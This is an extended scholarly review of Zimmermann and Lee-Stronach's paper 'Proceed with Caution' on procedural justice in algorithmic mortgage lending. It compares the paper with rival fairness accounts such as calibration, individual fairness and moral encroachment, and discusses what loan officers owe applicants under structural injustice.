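# Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach's "Proceed with Caution" on relying on algorithmic decisions

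## The paper's question and its lending example

*Proceed with Caution* (2021), by Annette Zimmermann and Chad Lee-Stronach, is a paper in moral and political philosophy about using predictive algorithms to decide, for example, who gets a loan, a job or a welfare benefit. Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach argue that in a society whose institutions hold some groups back, an algorithm can predict accurately and still fail to treat like cases alike. People who rely on its outputs must therefore deliberate before acting on them, and must sometimes suspend belief. Zimmermann was then at the University of York and Lee-Stronach at Northeastern University. Cambridge University Press put the paper online in July 2021, and it appeared in the January 2022 issue of the *Canadian Journal of Philosophy*, a special issue on the political philosophy of data and AI that Zimmermann edited with the philosophers Kate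 Vredenburgh and Seth Lazar. In their introduction to the issue's eight papers, *The Political Philosophy of Data and AI* (2022), the three editors observed that political philosophers had written rather little about the politics of these technologies, although other disciplines had written a good deal.

Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach deny that an algorithm's procedure is fair just because a computer applies the same rule to everyone. They find this assumption in much of the work on algorithmic fairness, where researchers had shown that algorithms can produce unjust outcomes but tended to take the fairness of the procedure for granted.

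Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach state their thesis in a stronger and a weaker form. In the abstract, they write that relying on algorithmic systems "is procedurally unjust" where structural injustice forms the background. In the introduction, they write that people who rely on such systems "run a significant moral risk" of acting unjustly unless they deliberate and intervene. The first wording implies that even a careful lender in an unjust society acts unjustly by using an algorithm at all, while the second allows that a careful lender may avoid the injustice. The second fits the rest of the paper better, because they later explain how people should rely on algorithms, and that advice would have little point if all reliance were unjust. The editors' summary also supports the second reading. In it, Zimmermann and colleagues describe the target as "deference to algorithmic outputs" and place the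 danger in relying on them "uncritically and entirely".

### Procedure, outcome and structure

Procedural justice concerns the rules and practices by which people reach a decision, and substantive justice concerns the resulting distribution of benefits and burdens. A just procedure can produce an unjust result, as when a court follows every rule of evidence and convicts an innocent person. In a few cases, a just procedure guarantees a just result. A fair coin toss, for example, has no correct result apart from the toss, so whatever comes up is fair. Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach, who take this contrast from John Rawls, do not think that algorithmic decisions generally work like coin tosses. Whether an algorithmic procedure is fair will often depend on whether its outcomes meet standards that hold independently of the procedure.

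Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach accept that people usually care more about a just outcome than about how it came about. But they argue that something is still lost when a decision-maker treats like cases differently, or when those affected have no chance to examine the reasons for a decision, even if the outcome happens to be right. They do not choose between theories of substantive justice, but they hold that any plausible theory must include principles for repairing past and present structural injustice. A reader who rejects this requirement will find much of the later argument hard to accept.

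Structural injustice arises when institutions and practices harm social groups by systematically limiting their members' options. Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach take the idea from the political theorist Iris Marion Young, who explained it in *Political Responsibility and Structural Injustice* (2003) through the story of Sandy. Sandy is a single mother of two whose landlord sells the building to a developer. She works as a sales clerk in a suburban mall and spends more than three hours a day commuting by bus. Flats near the mall cost too much, and the wait for a housing subsidy is about two years. She spends her savings on the down payment for a car so that she can live further out, and finds a one-bedroom flat forty-five minutes' drive from work. But the landlord wants three months' rent as a deposit, which she cannot pay, and she faces homelessness. Nobody in the story has cheated her, and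 one letting agent went out of his way to help. Young attributes Sandy's predicament to the normal actions of a large number of people, including mortgage lenders.

For Young, social justice concerns particular actions and policies only secondarily, through what they contribute to the structure. Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach regard their view as aligned with hers, but they add that a person acting within the structure has duties about what to find out and what to believe before deciding someone else's case.

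"Proceed with Caution" takes its account of structure from the philosopher Sally Haslanger. On this account, structures are shared practices that coordinate behaviour and resources, and so open some options to people and close others. Haslanger (2015), in *What is a (Social) Structural Explanation?*, uses an example of Alan Garfinkel's to show what such structures explain. A teacher decides in advance to award one A, 24 Bs and 25 Cs, and Mary gets the A. She got it because she wrote the best exam in a class graded on that curve. Her exam was thoughtful and original, but this does not explain her grade, since ten such exams would still have produced one A. Information in a credit file can need the same kind of explanation. A gap in someone's employment may have less to do with their diligence than with the childcare available where they live, and a lender who has only the file sees the gap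 without the reason for it.

### The Like Cases Maxim and Wide Procedural Justice

The Like Cases Maxim requires decision-makers to treat similar cases similarly and different cases differently. Philosophers disagree about what is sufficient for procedural justice, but Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach find wide agreement, from Aristotle to Rawls, that the maxim is at least necessary. It guards against arbitrariness, because if officials or lenders make exceptions without a reason, people can't form legitimate expectations about their own cases or count on the rules holding for others. They apply the maxim to private companies as well as courts and public bodies, because private decisions also shape social structures. For example, lenders who refused loans on racial grounds violated the maxim and created disadvantage that lasted for generations.

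On its own, though, the maxim doesn't settle any case. Any two loan applicants are alike in some respects and different in others, and someone has to decide which respects count. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart called the maxim "by itself incomplete", though he found "the germ at least of justice" in the bare idea of applying a general rule. Rawls wrote that the relevant similarities are "those identified by the existing norms". Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach cite both to show that the maxim depends on further moral principles. Rawls's phrase fits their argument poorly, however. The existing norms of American mortgage lending treat credit risk as what matters, and a lender who follows those norms consistently would seem to comply with the maxim. Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach need principles for criticising the existing norms.

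Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach call their own standard Wide Procedural Justice. It applies under nonideal conditions, meaning in societies that are not already just, and it has two parts. First, when decision-makers judge which cases are alike, they must take adequate account of how structural injustice makes people similar or dissimilar, and treat them accordingly. Second, those who rely wholly or partly on algorithmic procedures must scrutinise the outputs cautiously and critically, with the aim of reducing substantive injustice. The typical violations they list are systems that predict reoffending, allocate welfare services, or rank applicants for jobs and university places.

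Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach claim that if an institution uses an algorithm, it must design the procedure to capture features that injustice has shaped and that matter to justice, including those that are hard to see. They do not claim that a better algorithm is the remedy for structural injustice, and they allow that changing laws and institutions, or reconsidering whether to use an algorithm at all, may often be better. They also think the argument extends to procedures without computers, though they regard the algorithmic case as more urgent.

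### Automated Mortgage Lending

The paper's main example is a mortgage company in the United States that wants to maximise its expected profit. The law forbids it to base decisions on protected attributes, such as race or gender, but permits it to use an applicant's estimated risk of default. The company estimates that risk with a machine-learning model, which finds statistical patterns in historical lending data and compares each application with them. Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach assume that the model is highly accurate and that applicants with the same credit risk get the same verdict whatever their protected attributes. If credit risk is the property that makes cases alike, the company appears to satisfy the Like Cases Maxim.

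Four people apply. A is a single mother who has had no affordable, reliable childcare near her home or work. Her career has suffered, her record shows gaps in employment, and the gender pay gap reduced her earnings when she did have steady work. B and C are a couple living in a district with a history of redlining, the discriminatory practice that effectively shut Black and other marginalised communities out of loans. The district has few public amenities, underfunded schools and a polluting highway nearby. D presents the same credit risk but has not been disadvantaged by an unjust social situation, or at least not to the same degree.

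To use invented numbers, suppose the model estimates a 12% risk of default each for A, the couple and D, and the company refuses them all because it lends only below 10%. Suppose also that A's risk would have been 5% without the missing childcare and unequal pay, while D's would still have been 12%. Structural injustice then accounts for seven of A's twelve percentage points and none of D's. The 12% estimate is correct for both, because about twelve in a hundred applicants like A will default, as will about twelve in a hundred like D.

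A company that lends to A today takes on a 12% risk, so the 5% is not a better forecast, and the company's interest in profit gives it no reason to lend to her. Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach accept that applicants in A's position "might truly possess a high credit risk". They hold that a conception of similarity sensitive to structural injustice would weigh in favour of treating A, B and C differently from D. This does not mean that A must have the loan on the usual terms. The example also leaves open who should bear the cost of lending to her, which is a question of substantive justice.

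Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach present the case in a causal diagram, with circles for variables and arrows for causal influence. Arrows run from structural injustice to both the inputs, which are features on an application such as a zip code or employment history, and the target property, which is whether the applicant really is a high credit risk. The model uses the inputs to make a prediction, and the company bases its decision on that prediction. Structural injustice is not among the model's variables. It is an unobserved confounder, a hidden common cause that makes the inputs and the target property correlate. An address can predict default without causing it, because the same history shaped both the district and the finances of the people who live there.

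A hidden common cause misleads anyone who wants to know what would happen if conditions changed, but it does no harm to forecasts under present conditions and may even help them, since it makes the zip code informative. Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach point out that the model will keep predicting very accurately as long as the injustice is stable. If conditions improved, zip codes and similar features would lose their predictive value. In the invented case, suppose good childcare reached A's district, she recovered the lost ground and her risk fell to 5%. A model trained on the old records might still give 12%, which would be wrong only after this change.

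A's complaint is therefore about how the company compares her with D, not about predictive error. An applicant whom the model has misjudged can ask the company to correct its data or build a better model, but the model has A's risk right. She objects that the company treats the source of that risk as having no moral bearing on whether her case and D's are alike. "Proceed with Caution" also argues that decisions based on such predictions will cement the existing order. It does not trace how this happens in the lending case, though one plausible route is that a family without a mortgage builds up no home equity and so is in no stronger a position when it next applies. The charge of procedural injustice does not depend on that effect, since it concerns how the company compared the applicants.

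### A disagreement about arbitrary decisions

Another paper in the same issue, Creel and Hellman's *The Algorithmic Leviathan* (2022), challenges the idea that failing to treat like cases alike wrongs anyone. Creel and Hellman consider several meanings of "arbitrary" and conclude that an arbitrary decision is best understood as one made with a tool badly suited to the decision-maker's own ends. A lender who turns away good customers because of a quirk in its software is arbitrary in this sense. But the lender has no duty to an applicant to pursue its own profits efficiently, so an isolated arbitrary refusal does not wrong her. Creel and Hellman make exceptions where the lender has made a promise or invited people to rely on announced criteria, and for contexts such as criminal justice. They also hold that refusing someone because of her race wrongs her, but on grounds other than arbitrariness.

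Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach think arbitrary algorithmic decisions become seriously wrong when they are made at scale. If many lenders use one algorithm, or different algorithms trained on the same data, they may all refuse the same person. Systematically excluding someone from important opportunities requires a justification, and an arbitrary algorithm's output isn't one.

Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach hold instead that arbitrary decision-making is "always pro tanto wrong", meaning that arbitrariness always counts morally against a decision, though other considerations can outweigh it. They add that the history of racial injustice in American lending raises the stakes there, so a consideration must be stronger to excuse an arbitrary refusal.

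Part of this dispute is over the meaning of "arbitrary." Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach use it for a failure to treat like cases alike, while Creel and Hellman use it for a failure to serve one's own aims. But Creel and Hellman also discuss the maxim that like cases should be treated alike, and the disagreement about it is substantive. Following the legal scholar Peter Westen, they argue that people are alike or unlike only relative to a purpose. For example, a short woman and a tall man who are equally skilled at making widgets are alike for a widget factory but unlike for a men's basketball team. On this view, a rule that separates people who are alike for its purpose is less efficient, and Creel and Hellman have already argued that inefficiency wrongs no one.

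The mortgage company's model serves the company's purpose very well, so on this account the model is not arbitrary and A and D are alike. Creel and Hellman could still object if every lender in the market refused A, because they allow that even a tool that serves its users' aims may lack sufficient justification when the exclusion is severe enough. Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach want to say that something has already gone wrong at the first refusal. To say so, they need whether two applicants are alike to depend on more than the lender's purpose in sorting them.

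## Which cases are alike: blinding, fairness measures and rival accounts

On a common view, race and gender should never affect whether two applicants count as alike, and the surest way to achieve this is to keep both out of the data. Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach call this the Restricted Inputs Strategy. Under it, neither the mortgage company's data nor its model may include protected attributes. The paper traces the idea to *Plessy v. Ferguson* (1896), in which the US Supreme Court upheld racial segregation. Justice John Marshall Harlan, the lone dissenter, wrote that the constitution "is color-blind".

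### Keeping race and gender out of the data

The best-known objection to blinding is that it doesn't work, because other inputs carry the same information. Suppose a lender finds that a neighbourhood's average temperature helps to predict default. Redlined neighbourhoods are hotter than others because they have more heat-radiating pavement and fewer trees. A model that uses temperature therefore reflects the history of redlining, even though temperature seems to have nothing to do with race.

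Even if someone removed every such proxy, Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach would still object to the goal. A neutral rule has equal effects only if people start from a reasonably just baseline. Where they don't, the rule preserves existing disadvantage. They add that a policy of ignoring race can demean people by implying that the injustice they have experienced isn't real.

The objection Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach consider most important is that blinding hides how much race or gender affected the output. A lender who has only A's blinded file can't find out how far her being a woman in an unequal society explains the model's estimate. Nobody can then judge whether she and D are alike in the sense that Wide Procedural Justice requires. The objection about proxies shows only that blinding isn't enough. If blinding also obstructs the comparison, it can't be the necessary first step towards fairness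 that its defenders suppose it is. This objection also applies more widely than the others, because even when a model uses race openly, how injustice produced the pattern it has found may still be hidden.

The objection is weaker against a lender that keeps race out of its model but records it separately for auditors. Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach define blinding as keeping race out of the data too, which excludes this arrangement, but some people who favour blinding would presumably accept it. An audit would show whether the lender refuses one group more often, but it wouldn't by itself explain why.

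Hinsch (2026), in *Framing Computational Fairness and Non-Discrimination*, defends a very different account of fairness but also rejects blinding. Women cause fewer traffic accidents than men on average, yet they pay the same for insurance where insurers must ignore gender. They may also be better credit risks, in which case including gender would raise their scores. Hinsch's reason for including gender here is that it improves prediction. Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach want such information included even where it doesn't improve prediction, because past injustice may bear on how a lender should treat someone.

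### A formula for likeness

Computer scientists have proposed many formal fairness measures, meaning mathematical conditions on a model's scores, errors or outcomes. One of them resembles the Like Cases Maxim closely. Dwork, Hardt, Pitassi and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, require that

D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y).

Here x and y are two people, and d(x, y) is how different they are for the task at hand, on a scale from 0 to 1. M(x) gives the probability of each possible outcome for x, and D measures how far apart two such sets of probabilities are. For a loan that the company either approves or refuses, D is the difference between the two probabilities of approval. Suppose d(x, y) = 0.1 for two applicants. If the company approves one with probability 0.70 and the other with probability 0.62, the difference is 0.08 and the pair passes. If the probabilities are instead 0.70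 and 0.50, the difference is 0.20 and the pair fails.

The formula can't be applied until someone has chosen d. Dwork and colleagues assume that a suitable measure is available for each task, and mention similarity in creditworthiness as an example. A and D both have a 12% risk of default, so if d is the difference in estimated risk, d = 0 and the company must treat them identically. If d is instead the difference between the risks they would have had without structural injustice, which were 5% and 12%, then d = 0.07 and the company may treat them somewhat differently. The applicants and the data are the same in both cases, so we can choose between the two distances only by moral argument. Dwork and colleagues would probably agree. In an abstract for *Fairness Through Awareness*, they observe that similarity metrics are often hidden and present their work as opening the metric to public debate.

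Dwork and colleagues also prove that the condition guarantees equal approval rates for two groups only if the groups are distributed similarly under d. So if injustice has raised one group's credit risk and d measures credit risk, approval rates may differ. For such cases, they offer a separate method that equalizes the rates while preserving as much fairness between individuals as possible.

The inequality sets a maximum difference in how a model may treat two people, but no minimum. A company that refuses everyone satisfies it whatever d is, because D is then always 0. *What's fair about individual fairness* makes the same point with a system that recommends rejecting every college applicant. The condition therefore captures the maxim's requirement to treat like cases alike, but not its requirement to treat different cases differently.

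Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach quote the condition correctly, with its "at most", but then mistakenly describe it as making the distance between outcomes equivalent to the distance between people. The mistake matters because the condition sets only a maximum difference between outcomes, and their argument also needs a minimum. With d = 0.07, the company may approve A up to seven percentage points more often than D, but it may also treat them identically, or approve A up to seven points less often. A minimum would be easy to add to the formula, but someone would still have to decide whom the difference should favour.

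### Ascribed race and combined disadvantage

Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach also think that many fairness measures rest on too simple a picture of social groups. They regard race as a social construct. People ascribe it to one another, and the ascription affects lives because of the social positions that go with it. A dataset with a column for race makes race look like a fixed trait with effects of its own. But who counts as a member of a racial group varies from place to place, so whoever fills in the column makes a contestable choice.

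The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* shows why this can matter. Suppose a hiring model has no data on sex but treats a maths degree as a predictor of success as a programmer. If society steers men towards maths and women away from it, then on Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's view the model isn't really "unaware" of sex. Beigang, by contrast, proposes comparing pairs of people who match in every respect except race, which assumes that race can be separated from traits such as income. Whichever view is right, a lender can't tell from a label in a column how bearing that label has disadvantaged a particular applicant.

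Disadvantages can also combine in ways that addition doesn't capture. Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach borrow an example from the philosopher Katharine Jenkins, illustrated here with invented numbers. Suppose 80% of white men, 70% of white women and 60% of Black men have paid work. An additive model takes off ten points for being a woman and twenty for being Black, and predicts 50% for Black women. The true figure might be 75%, higher than for white women or Black men. Black women may face economic pressure to take paid work that white women don't, and employers may consider them, but not Black men, suitable for domestic service, where many jobs are available. Black women might still be at an unjust disadvantage when they apply for loans.

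One reply is to give Black women their own category, which does correct the employment estimate. Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach respond with a case in which the lender refuses both Ana, a Black woman, and Betty, a white woman who is similarly placed. Comparing refusals across groups, even very fine ones, would reveal nothing wrong. But the refusal may harm Ana more, because it will interact with later decisions in other parts of her life that disadvantage her in ways they don't disadvantage Betty.

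This example moves the argument from how well a model describes applicants to how a decision affects them. Formal methods can take some account of those effects too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a proposal by Long to set different thresholds for different groups where errors harm them to different degrees. Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach concede that many formal measures could be made less superficial, but they deny that mathematics can determine which cases are alike. They also worry that a lender that has satisfied some measure will wrongly believe it has acted justly.

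### Is the injustice in the procedure?

Someone could accept all of this about unjust histories and still hold that the mortgage company's model is fair. Much of the debate about this began with COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. In 2016 the news site ProPublica reported that COMPAS wrongly flagged Black defendants as future criminals at almost twice the rate of white defendants. Its defenders answered that a given COMPAS score corresponded to about the same rate of reoffending in both groups, a property called calibration within groups. Researchers then proved that if two groups reoffend at different rates, an imperfect tool can't both be calibrated and have equal error rates.

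Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, argues that of eleven proposed statistical criteria, only calibration could be a requirement of fairness. In his main example, each person receives a coin marked with its true chance of landing heads, and a random draw assigns each person to one of two rooms. An algorithm reads each coin and predicts heads if the chance is above one half. In one room, twelve people have coins marked 0.75 and eight have coins marked 0.125. In the other, ten have coins marked 0.6 and ten have coins marked 0.4. If the coins land heads exactly as often as marked, ten people in each room get heads. The algorithm wrongly predicts tails for one of those ten in the first room and for four in the second. Yet it treats nobody unfairly because of their room, so unequal error rates can't be unfair in themselves. The example doesn't rule out calibration,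 and Hedden gives a reason to care about it. If the same score meant one chance of default for women and another for men, using it would seem to treat people differently because of their sex.

The mortgage model is calibrated for applicants like A and D, but Hedden would still allow that A may have a complaint. He accepts that the unfairness may lie in background social conditions or in how people act on predictions, and he suggests remedies including reparations, tax changes and different risk thresholds for different groups. Since Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach count the human response as part of the procedure, some of their disagreement with him is only about where the procedure ends.

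The coin example is less persuasive about groups that injustice has shaped. Hedden does consider a version in which people acquired their features unfairly, but chance still assigns them to the rooms, so, unlike in A's case, the injustice has nothing to do with the groups being compared. *People are not coins* (Hertweck 2023) summarises a reply to Hedden in which Viganò and colleagues argue that morally distinct types of prediction call for different fairness constraints. Hedden anticipates the objection that people aren't coins and correctly points out that a single counterexample shows a criterion isn't always necessary. But error rates might still matter in an unjust society.

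Lazar and Stone's principle, as Loi, Di Bello and Cangiotti (2025) state it in *Evidence Without Injustice*, is that an algorithm is just only if nobody could improve its performance for disadvantaged groups without a disproportionate decline for advantaged ones. On their view, a gap in performance matters more if structural injustice caused it. This supports Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach's view that social facts bear on whether an algorithm is fair, but it doesn't help A, because the model is as accurate about her as about D.

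Hu's *Does calibration mean what they say it means* (2024) denies that calibration makes a score mean the same thing for everyone. People belong to many groups at once, and only a perfectly accurate algorithm is calibrated for all of them. Suppose 100 women and 100 men all have a score of 12% for risk of default, and half of each group live in a redlined district. Nine of the fifty women in the district default, as do three of the fifty women elsewhere. For the men, the figures are reversed. The default rate is then 12% among women, among men, inside the district and outside it. The score is calibrated by sex and by district, yet 18% of women in the district default, compared with 6% of women elsewhere. Hedden requires calibration only for "relevant" groups, but choosing them takes a moral argument, just as choosing d does.

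Others doubt that calibration is a general requirement. Loi and Heitz (2022), in *Is calibration a fairness requirement?*, hold that violating it is unfair in some cases and not in others, and Lippert-Rasmussen, in *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, argues that people don't ordinarily think a lack of calibration in hiring entails unfair bias. There is still a practical reason to want calibration. *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) points out that a decision-maker whose scores are miscalibrated by group has an incentive to treat people differently by group.

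Eva, whose account the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises, instead requires each group's average score to track its actual rate of the outcome. He finds it intuitively unfair to treat two groups as equally risky when one is riskier. The encyclopedia offers airport security as a counterexample, since everyone's bags are scanned although passengers don't all pose the same risk, and this seems fair. Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach could accept Eva's criterion for scores, because a score that hid a real difference in default rates would also hide an effect of injustice, but they would deny that it settles how the company should treat the applicants.

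Hinsch separates procedure from social structure most sharply. Hinsch considers a scoring procedure non-discriminatory if its predictions are equally reliable for every group. Among people a model marks as likely to default, the same share of women as of men should default. Comparing error rates among people who repay is a poor substitute, because a lender has to decide before it knows who will repay, and those rates can differ merely because the groups default at different rates. Hinsch treats social inequality as a matter of distributive justice, which requires that the burdens on individuals be proportionate and fit a just overall distribution.

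There is a good case for keeping these questions apart. A firm with unbiased promotions may still have few women at the top, while one with many women there may still promote Peter over the better-qualified Mary. A fairer promotion process would help Mary but might do little about the first firm's shortage of women. Hinsch also takes account of Ana's kind of complaint, counting it as a matter of distributive justice that a low credit rating does more damage to a poor person than to a well-paid professional.

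But Hinsch and Hedden disagree about the formal test. In the coin example, 75% of the predictions of heads come true in one room and 60% in the other, so an algorithm that Hedden considers perfectly fair would be unfair by Hinsch's measure. Hinsch allows some tolerance, but fifteen percentage points is a large gap. Hinsch also holds that people are equal cases for a scoring model if they share predictive features. This already answers the question of what makes cases alike, and is close to Creel and Hellman's appeal to the purpose of the sorting. Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach would say that Hinsch's answer needs a moral defence.

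Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach reply that sceptics who want to use "procedural" more narrowly can accept all the substantive conclusions and reject only the claim that these conclusions belong under one framework of procedural justice. This concedes more than the two authors suggest. If A's complaint is procedural, it is against the company, for the way it compared her with D, whereas a distributive complaint concerns how society shares out burdens. Hinsch would ultimately leave the question of proportionate burdens to a fair political process. A sceptic who drops the procedural label can keep the advice to lenders, but then needs another explanation of why A in particular can demand that her lender follow it.

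### A test that imagines the injustice away

Loi and colleagues come closer to A's complaint by proposing to test whether a piece of evidence would still be good evidence in a similar world without the relevant injustice. They compare two ways of deciding where to send police, one using historical crime records and the other using evenly distributed cameras that record crimes as they happen. Both send more patrols to minority neighbourhoods. In a just society, the cameras would still capture offenders, but past crime locations would mostly be poor guides to future ones, because segregation and disinvestment produced the clusters of crime. A busy railway station, however, might still attract pickpockets.

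To apply the test, one identifies the mechanism that links the evidence to the outcome and decides whether that mechanism is part of structural injustice. If it is, one imagines a world without the mechanism and considers whether the evidence would still be linked to the outcome. Loi and colleagues recommend more caution about imposing burdens on people based on evidence that fails the test. If the aim is to help people, they treat the failure as a further reason to use the evidence.

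They think a ZIP code would probably fail as evidence of creditworthiness, which counts against refusing B and C because of where they live. A's case is harder. Lack of childcare caused her employment gaps, but gaps may predict default simply because people without wages miss payments, which could happen in a just society too. Loi and colleagues reason this way about a drug that works less well in patients with diabetes. Injustice may have made diabetes more common in some communities, but the biology would be the same anywhere, so the diagnosis passes. By this reasoning A's employment gaps also pass, so the test doesn't protect her. But one could also argue that a just society would support people so well between jobs that gaps would no longer predict default. Loi and colleagues say something similar about patients with unstable housing, who do worse in treatment because they struggle to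 attend appointments or store their medicine.

The test therefore doesn't replace the judgement that Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach ask for, because its result depends on which mechanisms one considers unjust and how much of society one imagines changing. It gives a lender a more definite question than whether A and D are alike, and the answers could help in choosing d, but it doesn't determine how much better than D the company should treat B and C. *Procedural Fairness Through Decoupling Objectionable Data Generating Components* (2023) faces a similar difficulty. It proposes separating the objectionable parts of the process that generates the data from the rest, so someone must first decide which parts are objectionable.

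### Responses from other scholars

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions "Proceed with Caution" in one sentence, which likens the paper's arguments to Lazar and Stone's. Lin and Chen (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence in a Structurally Unjust Society*, make a parallel argument about health care. They cite an earlier essay that Zimmermann co-wrote, but not this paper. They also cite, in support, Hedden's remark that the source of unfairness may lie outside the algorithm.

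Kasirzadeh (2022), in *Algorithmic Fairness and Structural Injustice*, credits Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach with drawing attention to procedural justice, but objects that they quote Young only briefly and don't use her account to correct the limits of fairness metrics. They indeed don't discuss Young's theory of who is responsible for changing unjust structures. Kasirzadeh's example shows why that might matter. Mandy is a single mother in a city where a technology company's growth has driven up rents. An algorithm that satisfies a fairness metric grants her the maximum loan, but her rent is still high and she will probably accumulate debt. A could be in the same position if her lender recognised how she differs from D and gave her the mortgage but she still had no affordable childcare.

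## What caution requires of the person who decides

Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach think a lender could act unjustly even with a model that took full account of how injustice had shaped each applicant's prospects, because what the loan officer believes and does after seeing the score is also part of the procedure. Their positive proposal is mostly about the officer.

### Doxastic negligence

Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach call the officer's typical failing doxastic negligence ("doxastic" means "to do with belief"). A person is doxastically negligent if, purely on the basis of an algorithmic output about someone, she adopts a belief about what kind of treatment that person warrants. "Purely" means that she doesn't deliberate further about whether the output settles what she ought to do.

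Suppose two new applicants, Rosa and Victor, each have an estimated 12% risk of default. Rosa lives in a formerly redlined district and has gaps in her employment because she had no childcare. Victor has faced no comparable disadvantage. Suppose also that justice requires easier terms for Rosa but permits the company to refuse Victor. Frank, a loan officer, reads Rosa's score and immediately concludes, wrongly, that he should refuse her. His colleague Gina does the same with Victor, and her conclusion is right. Omar also gets Victor's file, but he asks what explains the score, whether the model has left out anything that matters to justice, and whether he needs to know more. He then decides to refuse Victor too.

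Frank and Gina are negligent, but Omar is not. Gina reached the right verdict only because she happened to have Victor's file, and she would have refused Rosa in the same way. Omar doesn't have to disagree with the model to avoid negligence. Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach say explicitly that a morally right belief can be negligent if the person who holds it never considered questions like Omar's.

Their definition concerns beliefs about treatment, but they soon apply it to beliefs about an applicant's creditworthiness, which they write that officers may not adopt purely on the basis of outputs, even very accurate ones. When they introduce the mortgage company, "creditworthiness" means estimated risk of default. On that meaning the claim is hard to accept, since an accurate model's estimate of 12% is good evidence that Rosa's risk is 12%, and they have already granted that her risk may truly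 be high. The claim makes more sense if "creditworthy" means that she ought to get credit, because an officer can then believe the estimate and still leave open whether to give her credit.

The definition also applies only when somebody forms a belief. If software refuses Rosa and no employee reads her file, nobody has been doxastically negligent about her in particular. Any negligence must lie with whoever decided that a score above 10% would settle every case.

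### Moral encroachment and a simpler argument

Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach connect the duty to avoid doxastic negligence with moral encroachment, the view that whether someone knows a proposition depends partly on the moral stakes. Spelled out, the argument runs as follows:

1. To act permissibly, an officer must justifiably believe, or even know, that she isn't doing wrong.
2. The higher the moral stakes, the more it takes to justify a belief or to know something.
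3. The stakes are high, for the officer as well as the applicant, when a decision may compound structural injustice.
4. When the stakes are that high, a score alone can't justify the belief that refusing the applicant isn't wrong.

It follows that the officer may not refuse Rosa on the score alone. The fourth premise is implicit in the paper.

The second premise involves moral encroachment. Basu explains it with a threshold in *Radical Moral Encroachment*. Someone may believe p on evidence E only if the probability of p given E is at least t, and higher stakes raise t. If a waiter says he is "pretty sure" a dish contains no nuts, that is enough for a diner who dislikes nuts to believe it, but not for a diner with a potentially fatal allergy.

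Basu's main case is a social club with 500 guests, five of them Black, and fifty staff, all of them Black. A member sees a well-dressed Black man and takes him for staff. On these numbers, the probability that she is right is 50 out of 55, or about 91%. Basu holds that her belief is unjustified and, in a variant of the case, that such a belief would be unjustified even if it were true. Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach say something close to this about officers like Gina. Basu also points out that knowing about the injustice isn't enough, because a visitor could treat the club's racism as one more reason to think the man is staff. Similarly, a lender who knows exactly how redlining damaged a district may trust the zip code more because of that knowledge.

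Hirvelä distinguishes a radical version of moral encroachment, on which a belief's justification depends on the moral status of the belief itself, from a moderate one, on which it depends on the moral status of the actions the belief licenses. Basu defends the radical version. Jorgensen Bolinger, whom Hirvelä counts as a moderate, points out in *Varieties of moral encroachment* (2020) that the versions address different problems and don't all face the same objections. Fritz, for example, argues in *Moral encroachment and reasons of the wrong kind* that the radical version can't properly connect the moral badness of a belief with its chance of being false. The lending argument doesn't need the radical version, because Rosa's complaint is about a refusal, not what Frank privately thinks of her.

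The main objection to every version is that moral stakes have no bearing on whether a belief is true. In *Evidentialism and Moral Encroachment*, Gardiner imagines a teacher who believes of half his class that they will do better than average and withholds belief about the other half. He may be kind, but he isn't reasoning well. An officer who accepted the 12% for Victor but withheld judgement about Rosa's risk, though the evidence for both was equally good, would make the same mistake.

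I think the argument can survive this, because the fourth premise isn't about Rosa's risk.

The question is whether refusing Rosa would be wrong, and a default score is only a small part of the evidence on that. Frank has too little to go on even if no special threshold applies. Gardiner argues similarly about the club, where the member ignored ordinary evidence such as the man's clothes. Gardiner is also sympathetic to the idea that people shouldn't form beliefs on weak or merely statistical evidence when better evidence is easy to get. Frank could have asked Rosa about the gaps in her employment.

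Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach don't insist on moral encroachment either. They fall back on the general principle that when the stakes are high and information is incomplete, people should gather more before acting. However accurate the score, the officer lacks information about how injustice has affected the applicant. This principle is much easier to accept, but it supports a slightly weaker conclusion. It implies that Gina was wrong to refuse Victor without checking, but leaves open whether her belief was itself at fault. It also needs a limit, since there is always more to find out. A sensible limit would be to require only information that could change the decision and isn't too difficult or expensive to get.

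### Caution about Outputs

Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach propose a rule called Caution about Outputs. People who rely on algorithmic procedures should aim for inputs that reveal as much as possible about the effects of structural injustice, and should take care before basing decisions on the outputs. Depending on the case, they may have to suspend belief about what an applicant merits, or delay acting. The rule is a response to higher-order uncertainty, uncertainty about how reliable or complete one's own assessment is. For example, an officer might estimate that missing childcare accounts for seven of Rosa's twelve percentage points and still have little idea how far to trust that estimate.

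Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach give the officer three questions, one of which is whether she has considered all the available options. Besides approval and refusal, these include different rates or conditions and social services. To find them, she has to ask what causes the applicant's risk and what would change it. If Rosa's income is irregular, a flexible payment schedule might make default less likely, but the company's records may contain no loans on such terms. Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach conclude that people can discover these interventions but predictive systems can't. This is true of the mortgage model, which only estimates risk, but less clear for general-purpose AI models, which can suggest other loan terms and reason about their effects. Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach reserve moral deliberation for human beings until there is trustworthy, value-aligned artificial general intelligence,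 which they called a "still distant" prospect in 2021.

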